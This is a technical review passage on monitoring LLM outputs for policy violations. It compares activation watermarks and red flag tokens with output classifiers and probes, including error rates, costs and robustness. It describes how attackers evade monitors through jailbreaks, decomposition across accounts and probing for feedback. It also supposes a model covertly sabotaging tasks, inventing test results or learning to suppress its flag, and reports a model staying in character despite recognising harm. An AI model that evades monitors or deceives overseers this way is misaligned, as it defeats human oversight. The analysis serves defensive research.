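The tests assume that the attacker sees the model's responses but never learns which ones the monitor flagged. That is realistic only if the provider does nothing the attacker can notice after the monitor flags a response.

If the provider blocks flagged responses, the attacker no longer needs a surrogate, because the blocks show which prompts fail. If 37% of the attacker's candidate prompts would escape detection, trying them one by one would turn up a working prompt in 2.7 attempts on average, without the attacker ever learning the key. Account bans reveal the same information more slowly, since the attacker loses an account with each failure. The attacker would still lose fewer than two accounts on average before finding a working prompt, which is a small obstacle if new accounts are cheap.

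With enough feedback, an attacker may even work out the key. KIDS, an earlier system for detecting intrusions into computer networks, also relied on a secret key to prevent evasion. Researchers later showed that an attacker could recover the key by sending KIDS a small number of test requests and observing its reactions. KIDS worked very differently from an activation watermark, so the attack might not carry over, but it shows that a key doesn't necessarily stay secret just because the provider never publishes it.

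The provider can give attackers less feedback by delaying its response. If it reviews flagged accounts once a month and closes many at once, an attacker can't easily tell which response led to the closure. The misuse continues in the meantime, which may be tolerable for spam but not for help with a weapon. A provider could also use a separate classifier to block the most dangerous text immediately and keep the watermark for silent review. Attackers could then learn about the classifier from what it blocks, but would get no direct information about the watermark.

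### Users who can't inspect the detector

Keeping the key secret hinders attackers, but it also prevents users from checking the detector for mistakes. Anyone can download an open guard model and test whether it flags harmless questions about, say, drug doses or sexual health. If the provider of a secret detector also hides the flags, a customer may not find out that the monitor made a mistake until it closes their account.

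The activation watermark paper acknowledges that internal detectors could enforce policies that users might contest, and that "detection hidden from users risks opaque surveillance without clear disclosures". It says the watermark needs to be part of a wider system that provides transparency, due process and oversight, but doesn't explain how such a system would work.

Aremu and colleagues are more specific in the separate paper on provenance watermarks. They want rules on who may authorise repeated tracing of an account, for what purposes and under whose oversight, and on how the people affected can contest it. They also ask providers to disclose how many users share a key, how long a key stays in use and who has access to the detector. An activation watermark doesn't identify accounts, but the provider stores flags alongside account records, so it raises similar questions.

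A provider could answer many concerns about secrecy without revealing the key. It could announce that it monitors responses, publish the policy and the measured false-positive rate, and tell users when a flag has led to a penalty. A user who appeals doesn't need to see the detector, because a person can read the flagged response and decide whether it broke the policy. But telling users which response led to the penalty gives attackers some feedback, so the provider would have to weigh fairness to wrongly flagged users against secrecy.

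Individual appeals won't reveal a systematic error, such as the detector flagging nurses five times as often as other users. An outside auditor could find such an error by running the detector on a large set of permitted responses. The auditor would need access to the detector but not the key, and would have to keep the scores confidential because detailed scores would give an attacker useful feedback.

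The provider might want to change the key after an audit, but that requires training a new model. Since evasion varied so much between keys, the auditor's findings might not hold for the new detector, and somebody would have to repeat at least part of the audit each time the key changed.

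## Which violations such a monitor can and cannot see

A secret key makes it harder to evade a monitor on purpose, but it has no effect on what the model has learned to mark. For a violation mark to give the right answer about an output, four conditions must hold:

- The model's hidden states reflect whatever makes the output a violation.
- Training has tied the mark to that feature in general, and not only to the training examples.
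- Permitted outputs lack the feature.
- The threshold lies between the scores of violating and permitted outputs.

The monitor can't detect a violation that depends on a fact missing from the conversation, because the model computes its hidden states from the conversation's text. If a policy bans users under 18, a maths answer to a 15-year-old breaks it, but the monitor would miss this violation if nothing in the conversation revealed the user's age. Training can also tie the watermark to the wrong feature. Pang and colleagues' models, for example, learned to react to the words "phishing email". A toxicology lecture may share most of its content with a poisoner's instructions, which can make the two hard to tell apart. Even a well-trained watermark may give violations and permitted answers overlapping scores, so that every threshold either misses some violations or flags some permitted answers.

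### Explicit instructions for serious harm

Step-by-step instructions for making a weapon should be the easiest violation to detect, because the text itself is the violation and few permitted answers resemble it. The experiments mostly test this kind of violation. The HarmBench prompts are open requests for harmful things, and Aremu and colleagues built their jailbreaks from the unsafe prompts in XSTest, another public collection. The jailbreaks disguise the requests without changing the content requested.

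Even so, the activation watermark's evasion rates of 34% to 68% come from requests of this kind. The watermark did best when the attacker translated the request into another language, and worst against nested fiction and AutoDAN's automated search.

Aremu and colleagues also report that the monitor missed harmful content when the model presented it as a story or a hypothetical, or included only a little of it in a harmless response. Small amounts get through because the monitor averages the token scores. If harmless tokens score −0.2, harmful ones score 0.4, and the harmful ones carry a tenth of the weight, the whole response scores −0.14, close to the −0.2 of an entirely harmless response. The red flag token needs to cross its threshold at only one position, so it may do better on such responses, but neither study compares the two.

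### The same biology answer for two people

A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous could both ask how it evades the immune system. If their conversations match word for word, the model computes the same hidden states and the same flag probability for both, so no threshold can flag one and pass the other. On a set of such pairs, the monitor's AUROC is 0.5 regardless of training.

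Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this problem with its existing classifiers. In about an hour, Claude drafted a complete grant application on immune evasion in poxviruses for a customer of a covert reseller. The classifiers didn't block it because the research aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus. Two other researchers used Claude in computational work on toxins, largely with therapeutic aims. The classifier mostly allowed this work by design, because Anthropic built it to keep novices from obtaining known catastrophic weapons. Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm.

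Much of the cause for concern lay outside the biology. The users hid their locations, the research had links to state programmes, and one researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions. Whether someone has broken that rule depends on where they are, so a monitor could not detect the violation from the answers alone, even if it analysed them perfectly.

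Anthropic concludes that safe access to this kind of help requires information about accounts and institutions, and that only trusted users should get the most capable biology models. A violation mark could be part of such a scheme. If each policy had its own direction, the provider could ignore the biology score for verified researchers and act on it for everyone else. Identity checks would then have to distinguish researchers from impostors.

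### A harmful project in harmless-looking pieces

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes direct harm, where a single message is enough to carry out a harmful aim, from decomposition attacks, where the user divides the work into requests that look harmless on their own. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for agents, each divided into three to nine parts (six on average). The division is meant to keep a capability and the details that make it harmful in separate parts. For example, one part might set up a program for sending messages, while another supplies the name of the person to harass. To check that the parts looked benign, the researchers showed each part to three guard models without the overall task or the neighbouring parts.

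A monitor that judged every response correctly would flag none of the answers, because each is permitted. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would have about a 6% chance of flagging at least one of the six answers, but it would be just as likely to flag an innocent user who makes six requests.

Some misusers already divide their work into parts that don't reveal its full purpose. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from a group building surveillance malware, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into ordinary web-development tasks across smaller sessions. A group developing guided weapons also divided its work so that no single session revealed the full purpose.

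If all the pieces of a harmful task arrive in one conversation, the hidden states can reflect how they fit together, and the model could in principle learn to give the mark in response to the combination. The red flag token's test on long conversations doesn't show that this happens, because each conversation ended with an openly harmful request. If the pieces arrive in separate conversations, the model doesn't have the earlier ones. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no signal computed from the requests, including the model's activations, can show whether accounts that the provider can't link are pooling their answers.

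The monitor may still catch one step of a task that has been divided into separate requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that an agent working through such a task typically does something harmful in itself, such as gaining access to credentials, several requests before it completes the task.

### Ordinary messages used for fraud

The fraudulent bank email could pass for a genuine notice, and much real fraud relies on equally ordinary text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who posed as lawyers offering to recover money their targets had lost in earlier scams. They most commonly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for a reply in the style of a lawyer. A translator can't tell from such a message that the law firm doesn't exist.

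Anthropic found a similar problem with a Russia-based buyer who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. The requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches each looked routine. But the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the work as a way around European trade controls. A monitor that passed every email might have flagged one of those briefings.

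In another case, a company used Claude to play the members of more than 20 dating apps while telling customers they were talking to real people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed the deception. In a small number of sampled cases, however, the model identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. Its hidden states presumably reflected the harm in those cases, so a mark trained on similar examples might have appeared even though the model didn't refuse.

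### Later policies and other models

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that nobody can list every harmful aim in advance. A provider will therefore keep adding rules after it has trained the mark into the model. Anthropic, for example, recently introduced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. An existing mark may happen to cover a new rule if the newly banned text resembles its training examples. Otherwise, the provider has to retrain the model.

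Relaxing a rule also creates false positives. If a provider allows a type of security research that it used to ban, the mark will still appear in that research.

Output from another company's model also lacks the mark. Anthropic found a reseller platform that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that misusers increasingly appear to combine several models. A refusal may not stop an operation. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI learned about the campaign partly from this editing task, which a monitor of harmful output might well not have flagged.

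### Whose view of harm the mark learns

The mark's standard of harm comes entirely from its training labels. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their flag and harmfulness "relies on the data provided", and warn that others could reuse work of this kind for censorship. If a provider labelled criticism of a government as harmful, the same training would teach the model to flag it.

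The BeaverTails labels and the guard model used in training determine what the activation watermark treats as harmful. In the tests, a GPT model judges whether each response is harmful from the prompt and response alone. It is instructed to look for responses that enable harm, and to treat refusals, educational material and vague answers as safe. It would probably label one of the Russian buyer's quote requests safe, so the experiment would not count it as a miss if a monitor failed to flag that request.

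A monitor can look better than it is if it misses the same violations as the judge that labels the test. Suppose a test contains 100 real violations and the judge labels 80 of them as violations. The mark, which was trained to a similar standard of harm, catches 60 of those 80 but only two of the other 20. The measured detection rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, while the true rate is 62%. If the judge instead labels harmless responses as violations, the measured rate falls, because the monitor is counted as missing them. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may inherit the labellers' blind spots, but they don't estimate the size of the effect. Estimating it would require people who know the policy to independently label a sample that includes responses the judge labelled safe.

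### What a flag is worth when violations are rare

Suppose a service produces a million responses a day and 100 of them break the policy. The table compares two monitors, assuming a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag.

| | 50% detection, 1% false positives | 80% detection, 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Permitted responses flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 |
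| Share of flags that are correct | 0.5% | 44% |
| Daily review time | 335 hours | 6 hours |

Most of the improvement comes from the lower false-positive rate. A flag multiplies the odds of a violation by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Before any flag, the odds are about 1:10,000. A flag from the weaker monitor multiplies them by 50, to 1:200, and a flag from the stronger one multiplies them by 8,000, to 4:5. Raising the weaker monitor's detection rate from 50% to 100% would only double the odds after a flag.

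The weaker monitor's rates match those of the conditional text watermark in the harmful-content experiment. The stronger monitor's rates come from the test with 20 planted secrets. None of the three studies of violation marks reports such rates for ordinary policy violations.

If the provider automatically blocked every flagged response, the weaker monitor would block 200 permitted answers for each violation it stopped, which few services could accept. The stronger monitor would block about 100 permitted answers to stop 80 violations. That might be reasonable if the violations were help with weapons, but it would be harder to justify for spam.

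Human review has similar limits. Checking the weaker monitor's flags would take about 42 people working eight hours a day, and only one flag in 200 would mark a real violation. One person could check the stronger monitor's daily flags within a working day. To find one violation that the weaker monitor had missed, reviewers would have to read an average of nearly 20,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses.

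Flags become more useful when the provider counts them by account. Suppose the million responses come from 50,000 accounts with 20 responses each, and ten of them produce ten violations each. If the weaker monitor's errors are independent and the provider reviews only accounts with at least four flags, it will review about eight of the ten misusers and only two innocent users.

But false flags are unlikely to be independent, because some people regularly ask about sensitive subjects. Suppose 500 of the innocent accounts belong to people such as nurses and toxicologists, and the monitor wrongly flags 20% of their responses. The overall false-positive rate could still be 1%, but nearly 300 of these accounts would reach four flags. Someone misusing the model could also stay below the limit by spreading the work across accounts. The group that built the surveillance malware used free accounts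 across 16 organisations.

Providers therefore combine flags with other evidence. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through both automated safeguards and investigations. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators review suspicious activity and, where the evidence allows, identify who is behind it. The decisive clue may be in a harmless conversation. OpenAI reports that some workers at Cambodian scam centres identified themselves as scammers, for instance by giving that as their occupation when asking for tax advice. No content monitor should flag tax advice, but a flag elsewhere in the account could lead an investigator to read it. The investigator can do so only if the provider keeps the conversations, and the reseller platform that Anthropic investigated used a service that stored no content.

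### Misuse by users and misconduct by the model

Every violation discussed so far starts with a user who wants something prohibited. A model could also break the rules without the user's knowledge, for example by inventing test results and hiding that it did so. The studies don't test whether a violation mark would appear in that case. Aremu and colleagues define the attacker as someone who sends prompts to the model, and Xhonneux and colleagues consider people who reach it through a website or programming interface. In both studies, the violations used in training are harmful answers that a misuser might seek.

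Concealed misconduct would be harder to label. A judge that receives only the prompt and the response can't tell invented test results from real ones, so someone would have to rerun the tests. The model's hidden states may well differ when it is deceiving a user, but there is no reason to expect a watermark trained on answers about weapons and fraud to respond to that difference.

Secrecy would also offer less protection, because a provider can hide the key from users, but the model's own weights produce the signal. If developers penalised flagged responses during further training, the model might learn to suppress the mark instead of behaving better. Researchers could study this by training a model to covertly sabotage some programming tasks, teaching it to mark a few kinds of sabotage, and checking whether the mark appears in the others. They would then need to repeat the test after further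 training that rewards the model for avoiding flags.

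## Comparison with classifier-based output filters

A provider can monitor for policy violations without training a signal into its model. The usual tools are guard models, which classify text, and activation probes, which classify the served model's hidden states. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm.

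Probes and activation watermarks use almost the same arithmetic, because both measure how far a hidden state points in some direction. A probe's developer leaves the model unchanged and searches for a direction that already separates harmful from harmless text, whereas an activation watermark's developer picks a random direction and trains the model to use it.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

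*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier for the prompt and another that checks the response as the model writes it. Both learn from synthetic examples that follow a "constitution", a written account of what is harmful and what is allowed. Cunningham and colleagues report that this system increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

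Attackers found two ways around the design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to assemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". A classifier that reads the response without the prompt then detects nothing wrong. Such attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

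Anthropic therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. This used 50% more compute, so the company put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the latest version, a linear probe screens the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

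| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The first row is a later implementation of the 2025 design. If it adds about 23% to the cost of running the model, as the original design did, the latest system adds less than 1%. A jailbreak counts as serious if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons at least half as fully as an undefended model would.

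The evidence that the latest system uses less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the latest system. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

The refusal rates include correct refusals, so the latest system's false-positive rate on production traffic is at most about 0.05%. Its detection rate on that traffic is unknown, because nobody knows how many violations the traffic contained. In a separate test, Cunningham and colleagues ran their monitors on about 7,000 attempts by human attackers, with thresholds that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. Harmful answers got past the best probe in about 1.4% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with the activation watermark's evasion rate of 34% to 68%, because the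 test covered a narrower set of topics and may count attempts that drew no harmful answer.

### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader classifiers. When one fires, the system sends the request to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing it. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. It had blocked almost all biology questions because it judged that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon.

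Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Users should now get answers to most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no detection rate from before or after the update. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% comes from a better classifier and how much from a higher threshold. A change of policy can also reduce false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users are now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities.

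Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". ITPro quotes the company as saying that a bug bounty paying outsiders to find flaws produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. However, Aremu and colleagues note that the US government had Fable 5 suspended three days after its release, following a report of a potential bypass.

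### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the prompt, not the response. For comparison, the researchers gave Gemini models written instructions to classify the same prompts.

The probe selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short attack requests, 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged fewer ordinary prompts (0.3%) but more harmless security questions (14%). It missed the same share of short requests (8.6%), but only 14% of the longer conversations and 21% of the stories. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini.

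Long prompts caused the worst failures. When the researchers buried attack requests in large amounts of code, a linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of them. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 5 each and 990 harmless ones score −1. The average is −0.94, close to the −1 that a prompt of only harmless tokens would score. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which in this example is 5. It missed only 3% of the buried attacks.

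The activation watermark also averages its token scores, though only over the response, so Google's remedy might help it with long responses. Researchers could try the remedy without retraining the watermarked model, because it changes only how the monitor combines the scores.

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for real users. They don't give error rates from that deployment.

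### The activation watermark against three classifiers

Aremu and colleagues ran what appears to be the only direct comparison between a violation mark and classifiers. They tested two open 8-billion-parameter guard models and a probe, using four families of jailbreaks that were not adapted to any of the monitors. Each cell gives the evasion rate at a 1% false-positive rate, followed by the AUROC.

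| Jailbreak family | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard | Activation probe | Activation watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken (codes and misspellings) | 64% / 0.72 | 61% / 0.93 | 33% / 0.97 | 46% / 0.93 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 85% / 0.82 | 77% / 0.87 | 86% / 0.87 | 67% / 0.92 |
| Multilingual (other languages) | 66% / 0.44 | 39% / 0.92 | 62% / 0.95 | 34% / 0.96 |
| AutoDAN (automated search) | 90% / 0.41 | 88% / 0.79 | 75% / 0.87 | 68% / 0.90 |

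The watermark missed the fewest violations in three families, and the probe missed the fewest in Jailbroken. The watermark's 7-point lead over the probe on AutoDAN could be due to chance if the test used about 168 responses, as the published fractions suggest. On Multilingual, the two have almost the same AUROC, but the probe missed nearly twice as many violations at the threshold a provider might use.

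The probe is the most useful baseline because it was trained on the same data and layer as the watermark. Any differences between them should therefore come from the fine-tuning and secret key that the watermark adds. Secrecy can't have helped in this test, since the attackers weren't trying to evade a monitor. The watermark most likely did better because fine-tuning moved harmful and permitted responses further apart than they were in the original model. If so, a provider could get the same benefit by fine-tuning the model towards a publicly known direction.

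A better probe might close the gap. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results from a probe that read every layer, and performance fell as they removed layers. At Google, the selected probe had an overall error (a weighted mix of misses and false alarms) of 2.6%, compared with 6.2% for the simple averaging probe. Aremu and colleagues trained 72 versions of the watermark to find good settings, and a similar search might have improved their probe.

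The comparison also leaves out production systems. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are open models that cover many kinds of harm, while Anthropic trains its classifiers for a few dangerous subjects and has people spend hundreds of hours trying to get past them. If the watermark beats Llama Guard, that is weak evidence that it would beat the classifiers on Claude.

### Running costs

The activation watermark on Qwen2.5-7B needs about 14,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly half for the dot product and half for the length of the hidden state. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter guard model needs about 16 billion. That is more than the served model uses, so adding the guard model would roughly double the total computation. The saving matters less for a larger served model, because the same guard model would add only 2% to one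 that used 400 billion parameters per token.

In practice, a probe needs as little compute as a watermark. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Saving compute is therefore a reason to read hidden states, but it doesn't favour a watermark over a probe. Screening also greatly reduces the compute that guard models use, because most traffic never reaches them.

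### Changing the policy or the model

For the August biology update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, asked experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it. This took several weeks but did not involve retraining Fable 5. Google's prompted classifiers are even easier to change, since a provider can edit the instructions.

When a policy changes, a provider that uses a violation mark has to retrain the model that serves its customers, then check again that the model's abilities, refusals and false-positive rate are acceptable. Xhonneux and colleagues offer a partial solution. They stored the training for the red flag token in a LoRA module, a compact set of weight changes that developers can add to a model or remove. A provider could retrain only this module, but it would still need to repeat the tests because the module alters the served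 model.

A new version of the main model has different hidden states, so for every method that reads them, the provider has to train a new probe or embed the watermark again. A guard model can read the new version's text immediately, although the provider should still check the guard model's error rates.

### The effect on permitted requests

A filter doesn't change the served model, so the responses it lets through are as good as before. The harm comes from the permitted requests it blocks, at most about one in 2,000 for Anthropic's latest system in the table. The activation watermark also produces false flags, and it slightly weakens the model. The model scores 2.2 points lower on a programming test, or about one extra failure in every 45 short programs.

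This comparison depends partly on what the provider does after a flag. A user loses the answer if a filter blocks it, gets a weaker answer if Fable 5 falls back, and may notice nothing if the provider only reviews the answer later. The drop in programming ability affects users even when the monitor flags nothing.

### Text from other companies' models

A company that builds an app on several vendors' models usually receives only text, not hidden states. It can run a guard model on all of that text, but it can't use a probe or read an activation watermark. Scoring the text with its own watermarked model would require a full run of a second model, as a guard model does.

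### Stopping a response partway through

Anthropic's exchange classifier checks each new batch of tokens as the model writes, and its probe updates a running score at every token. The running score is an exponential moving average:

new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous average

The constant α controls how quickly old scores lose their influence on the average. With α = 0.5 and a starting average of 0, token scores of 4, 0 and 0 give averages of 2, 1 and 0.5. Scores of 4, 4 and 4 give 2, 3 and 3.5. With a threshold of 2.5, the monitor lets the first response continue despite its one high score but stops the second after two tokens.

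Such a probe is hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving most of the weight in training to the tokens to which the probe assigns the highest probability of harm. The probe can then rate the shared paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty.

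The red flag token also provides a reading at every position. A provider could compute a moving average of the activation watermark's token similarities, but Aremu and colleagues calibrated their threshold only for finished responses. Using the watermark to block text would also give attackers feedback, which the provider must withhold to keep the watermark secret.

### Explaining a flag to a reviewer

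A probe or an activation watermark gives the reviewer a score. The provider could also highlight the tokens where the score rose, which would help with a long response. Separate directions for each policy could identify which policy is involved, but the only test of this so far used planted secrets, not real policies. A prompted language model can write an explanation for the reviewer to compare with the response, although the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

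### Whether the monitors miss the same violations

A second monitor helps only if it catches violations that the first one misses. On DeepInception, the watermark missed 67% of harmful responses and Qwen3Guard missed 77%. If their misses were independent, 52% of harmful responses would evade both. If Qwen3Guard missed everything the watermark missed, the combined evasion rate would stay at 67%. On Multilingual, the combined rate would range from 13% with independent misses to 34% with complete overlap.

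These figures slightly overstate how well the combination performs, because two monitors that each flag 1% of permitted responses could together flag up to 2%. To keep the total at 1%, the provider would have to raise the thresholds, and each monitor would then miss more violations.

Xhonneux and colleagues claim that combining the red flag token with a classifier reduces correlated failures. They point out that the flag is part of the model's output and becomes input for the tokens that follow, whereas a classifier judges the text from outside. The two could therefore plausibly make different mistakes. But their reported success rates combine the flag with the model's refusals, so they don't measure how often the flag and a classifier fail together.

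Hidden states seem to contain useful information that text classifiers miss. The best available evidence comes from Anthropic, where Cunningham and colleagues ranked the red-team exchanges by each monitor's score. The rankings from the probe and a classifier agreed less than those from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

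The activation watermark may be less independent of output classifiers than Anthropic's probe is. A relative of Qwen3Guard marked where the harmful part of each training response began, and fine-tuning then changed the hidden states to fit those labels. In the comparison above, the four jailbreak families had the same order of difficulty for the watermark and Qwen3Guard, with Multilingual the easiest, followed by Jailbroken, DeepInception and AutoDAN. The probe's order was different. Four families are too few for a firm conclusion, and two monitors can have similar averages while missing different responses. Aremu and colleagues could settle this by counting how many responses in each family got past both monitors.

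### Using a violation mark with a classifier

The cheapest arrangement to run is a cascade, in which a cheap monitor checks everything and an expensive one checks only the doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

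A violation mark could take the probe's place in such a system. The first threshold could be far more lenient than 1%, because a false flag would lead only to a second check. But the second stage can't catch violations that the first stage misses. If the mark caught 80% of violations at the lenient threshold and the classifier confirmed 90% of those, the system would catch 72%.

The provider could instead run both monitors on everything and average their scores, so that a high classifier score could make up for a weak mark. This gives up most of the savings, so it would make sense mainly for the most dangerous subjects, where one missed response could do great harm.

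None of these accounts from Anthropic and Google mentions a violation mark. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar approach at OpenAI, where a fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology and a second one, which needs more compute, runs only when necessary. A provider might have reasons not to announce a silent monitor, so violation marks could be in use without a public report. Without such reports, there are no production figures for violation marks to compare with those for classifiers and probes.

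## Whether the signal survives deployment

Researchers test a watermark on one version of a model with one set of settings. A company that deploys the model may train it further, compress it, add a system prompt and let customers change its sampling settings. Users then copy, edit and translate the text.

The provider reads the red flag token and the activation watermark on its own computers while the model is writing. Changes to the model can weaken these signals, but a user cannot remove a recorded flag by changing the text. A conditional text watermark has to survive changes to both the model and the text, because its main advantage is that someone can detect it outside the service.

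### Fine-tuning, quantization and pruning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, and pruning sets the least important weights to zero. Companies use quantization and pruning to make a model cheaper to run.

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests, using their French watermark. They count 25 common deployment scenarios, although their main results table lists 23. In five more scenarios, someone tries to defeat the watermark. In each scenario, they asked each of three models 1,000 French questions, joined the answers and ran the detector at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They did this five times per model, and the detector found the watermark every time.

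The scenarios include 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, and two pruning methods that each removed 20% or 50% of the weights. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on two sets of general questions and one set of maths problems, either changing all the weights or training a LoRA module. A competing method, which teaches a model fixed answers to 1,024 questions, survived only one of the 18 fine-tuning runs and failed on every model when pruning removed half the weights.

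Another experiment is closer to the safety case because the watermark was tied to a subject rather than a language. The researchers took a 3-billion-parameter model that could only continue text and trained it to watermark its writing on health. They then taught it to answer questions in a chat format, as developers often do with such models. When they pooled the answers to 1,000 health questions, the detector still found the watermark in all five runs.

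Limiting the watermark to one domain seems to make it more durable. To the researchers' surprise, fine-tuning on unrelated data weakened the watermark more when they put it in everything a model wrote. This may be because training on maths problems changes how a model writes in general but has little effect on how it writes French.

By the same reasoning, a harmful-content watermark might survive fine-tuning for customer service. But someone who wants to remove a model's refusals may well train it on harmful examples, the kind of text that should carry the watermark. In the closest test, Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned their models on French conversations. The signal in each answer weakened, and they could still detect it only because they had so many answers.

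### One response instead of a thousand

The perfect score doesn't show that a safety monitor would still work after these changes. A developer who suspects that a company is using its model can keep asking questions until it has enough text, but police who have one fraudulent email can't get 1,000 of them from the sender.

A thousand answers of 200 tokens each contain 200,000 tokens. About 25% of these would be green by chance, and with that many tokens, a share of 25.3% is enough to pass the test. That is about 0.6 extra green tokens per answer, too few to detect in a single answer. The share needed is somewhat higher in practice because the detector drops repeated token combinations.

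One of the targeted tests shows how little signal may be left in each answer. The researchers rewrote the 8-billion-parameter model's answers with a paraphrasing model that Diaa and colleagues had trained to remove red-green watermarks. The detector then needed about 50 answers to find the watermark. If 50 answers together just reach the required z-score of 3.1, a single answer scores about 0.4 on average. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector would catch roughly 3% of such answers, which is only slightly better than chance.

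The harmful-content watermark is weaker to begin with. Even on an unmodified model, the detector caught only half of the 200-token completions at a 1% false-positive rate. If a change to the model or the text halved the surplus of green tokens, detection would fall to about 12%, assuming all completions carry a similar signal. Completions would then have to be four times as long for the detector to catch half of them again.

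### Adding the red flag token back

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading examples. A customer could use this to remove the model's safety training, and the red flag token might disappear too. Xhonneux and colleagues tested a way to restore the token afterwards.

They first stored the red flag training in a LoRA module. They then took the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and fine-tuned it on about 100 harmful examples, as an attacker might. Finally, they added the module to the altered model. If *W* stands for the original weights, *A* for the attacker's changes and *F* for the module, the provider serves a model with the weights

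W + A + F

The module *F* is absent while the attacker's training produces *A*, so the uploaded examples can't directly train the model to suppress the flag. If *A* still interferes with the flag, the provider can add *F* a second time and serve *W* + *A* + 2*F*, but this would also increase any side effects of the module.

The researchers report that the restored flag still worked well on harmful responses. They plot detection against false positives but don't state rates in the text. The version that learned the flag only as the first token of a response did poorly in this test, although it had been nearly as good as the full method against most attacks on the unaltered model. A second module, which stored adversarial training, made the model more robust still. The flag module didn't significantly affect how much the model gained from harmless fine-tuning on school-level maths.

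This is the only test of a violation mark on harmful responses after fine-tuning, but it covers one small model, one kind of attack and the same small set of benign prompts as before. It also doesn't show whether a flag that was in the model from the start would survive the attack. This limitation matters less for a provider that runs the fine-tuning service, because it can add the module to every customer's model.

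### What the activation watermark needs in service

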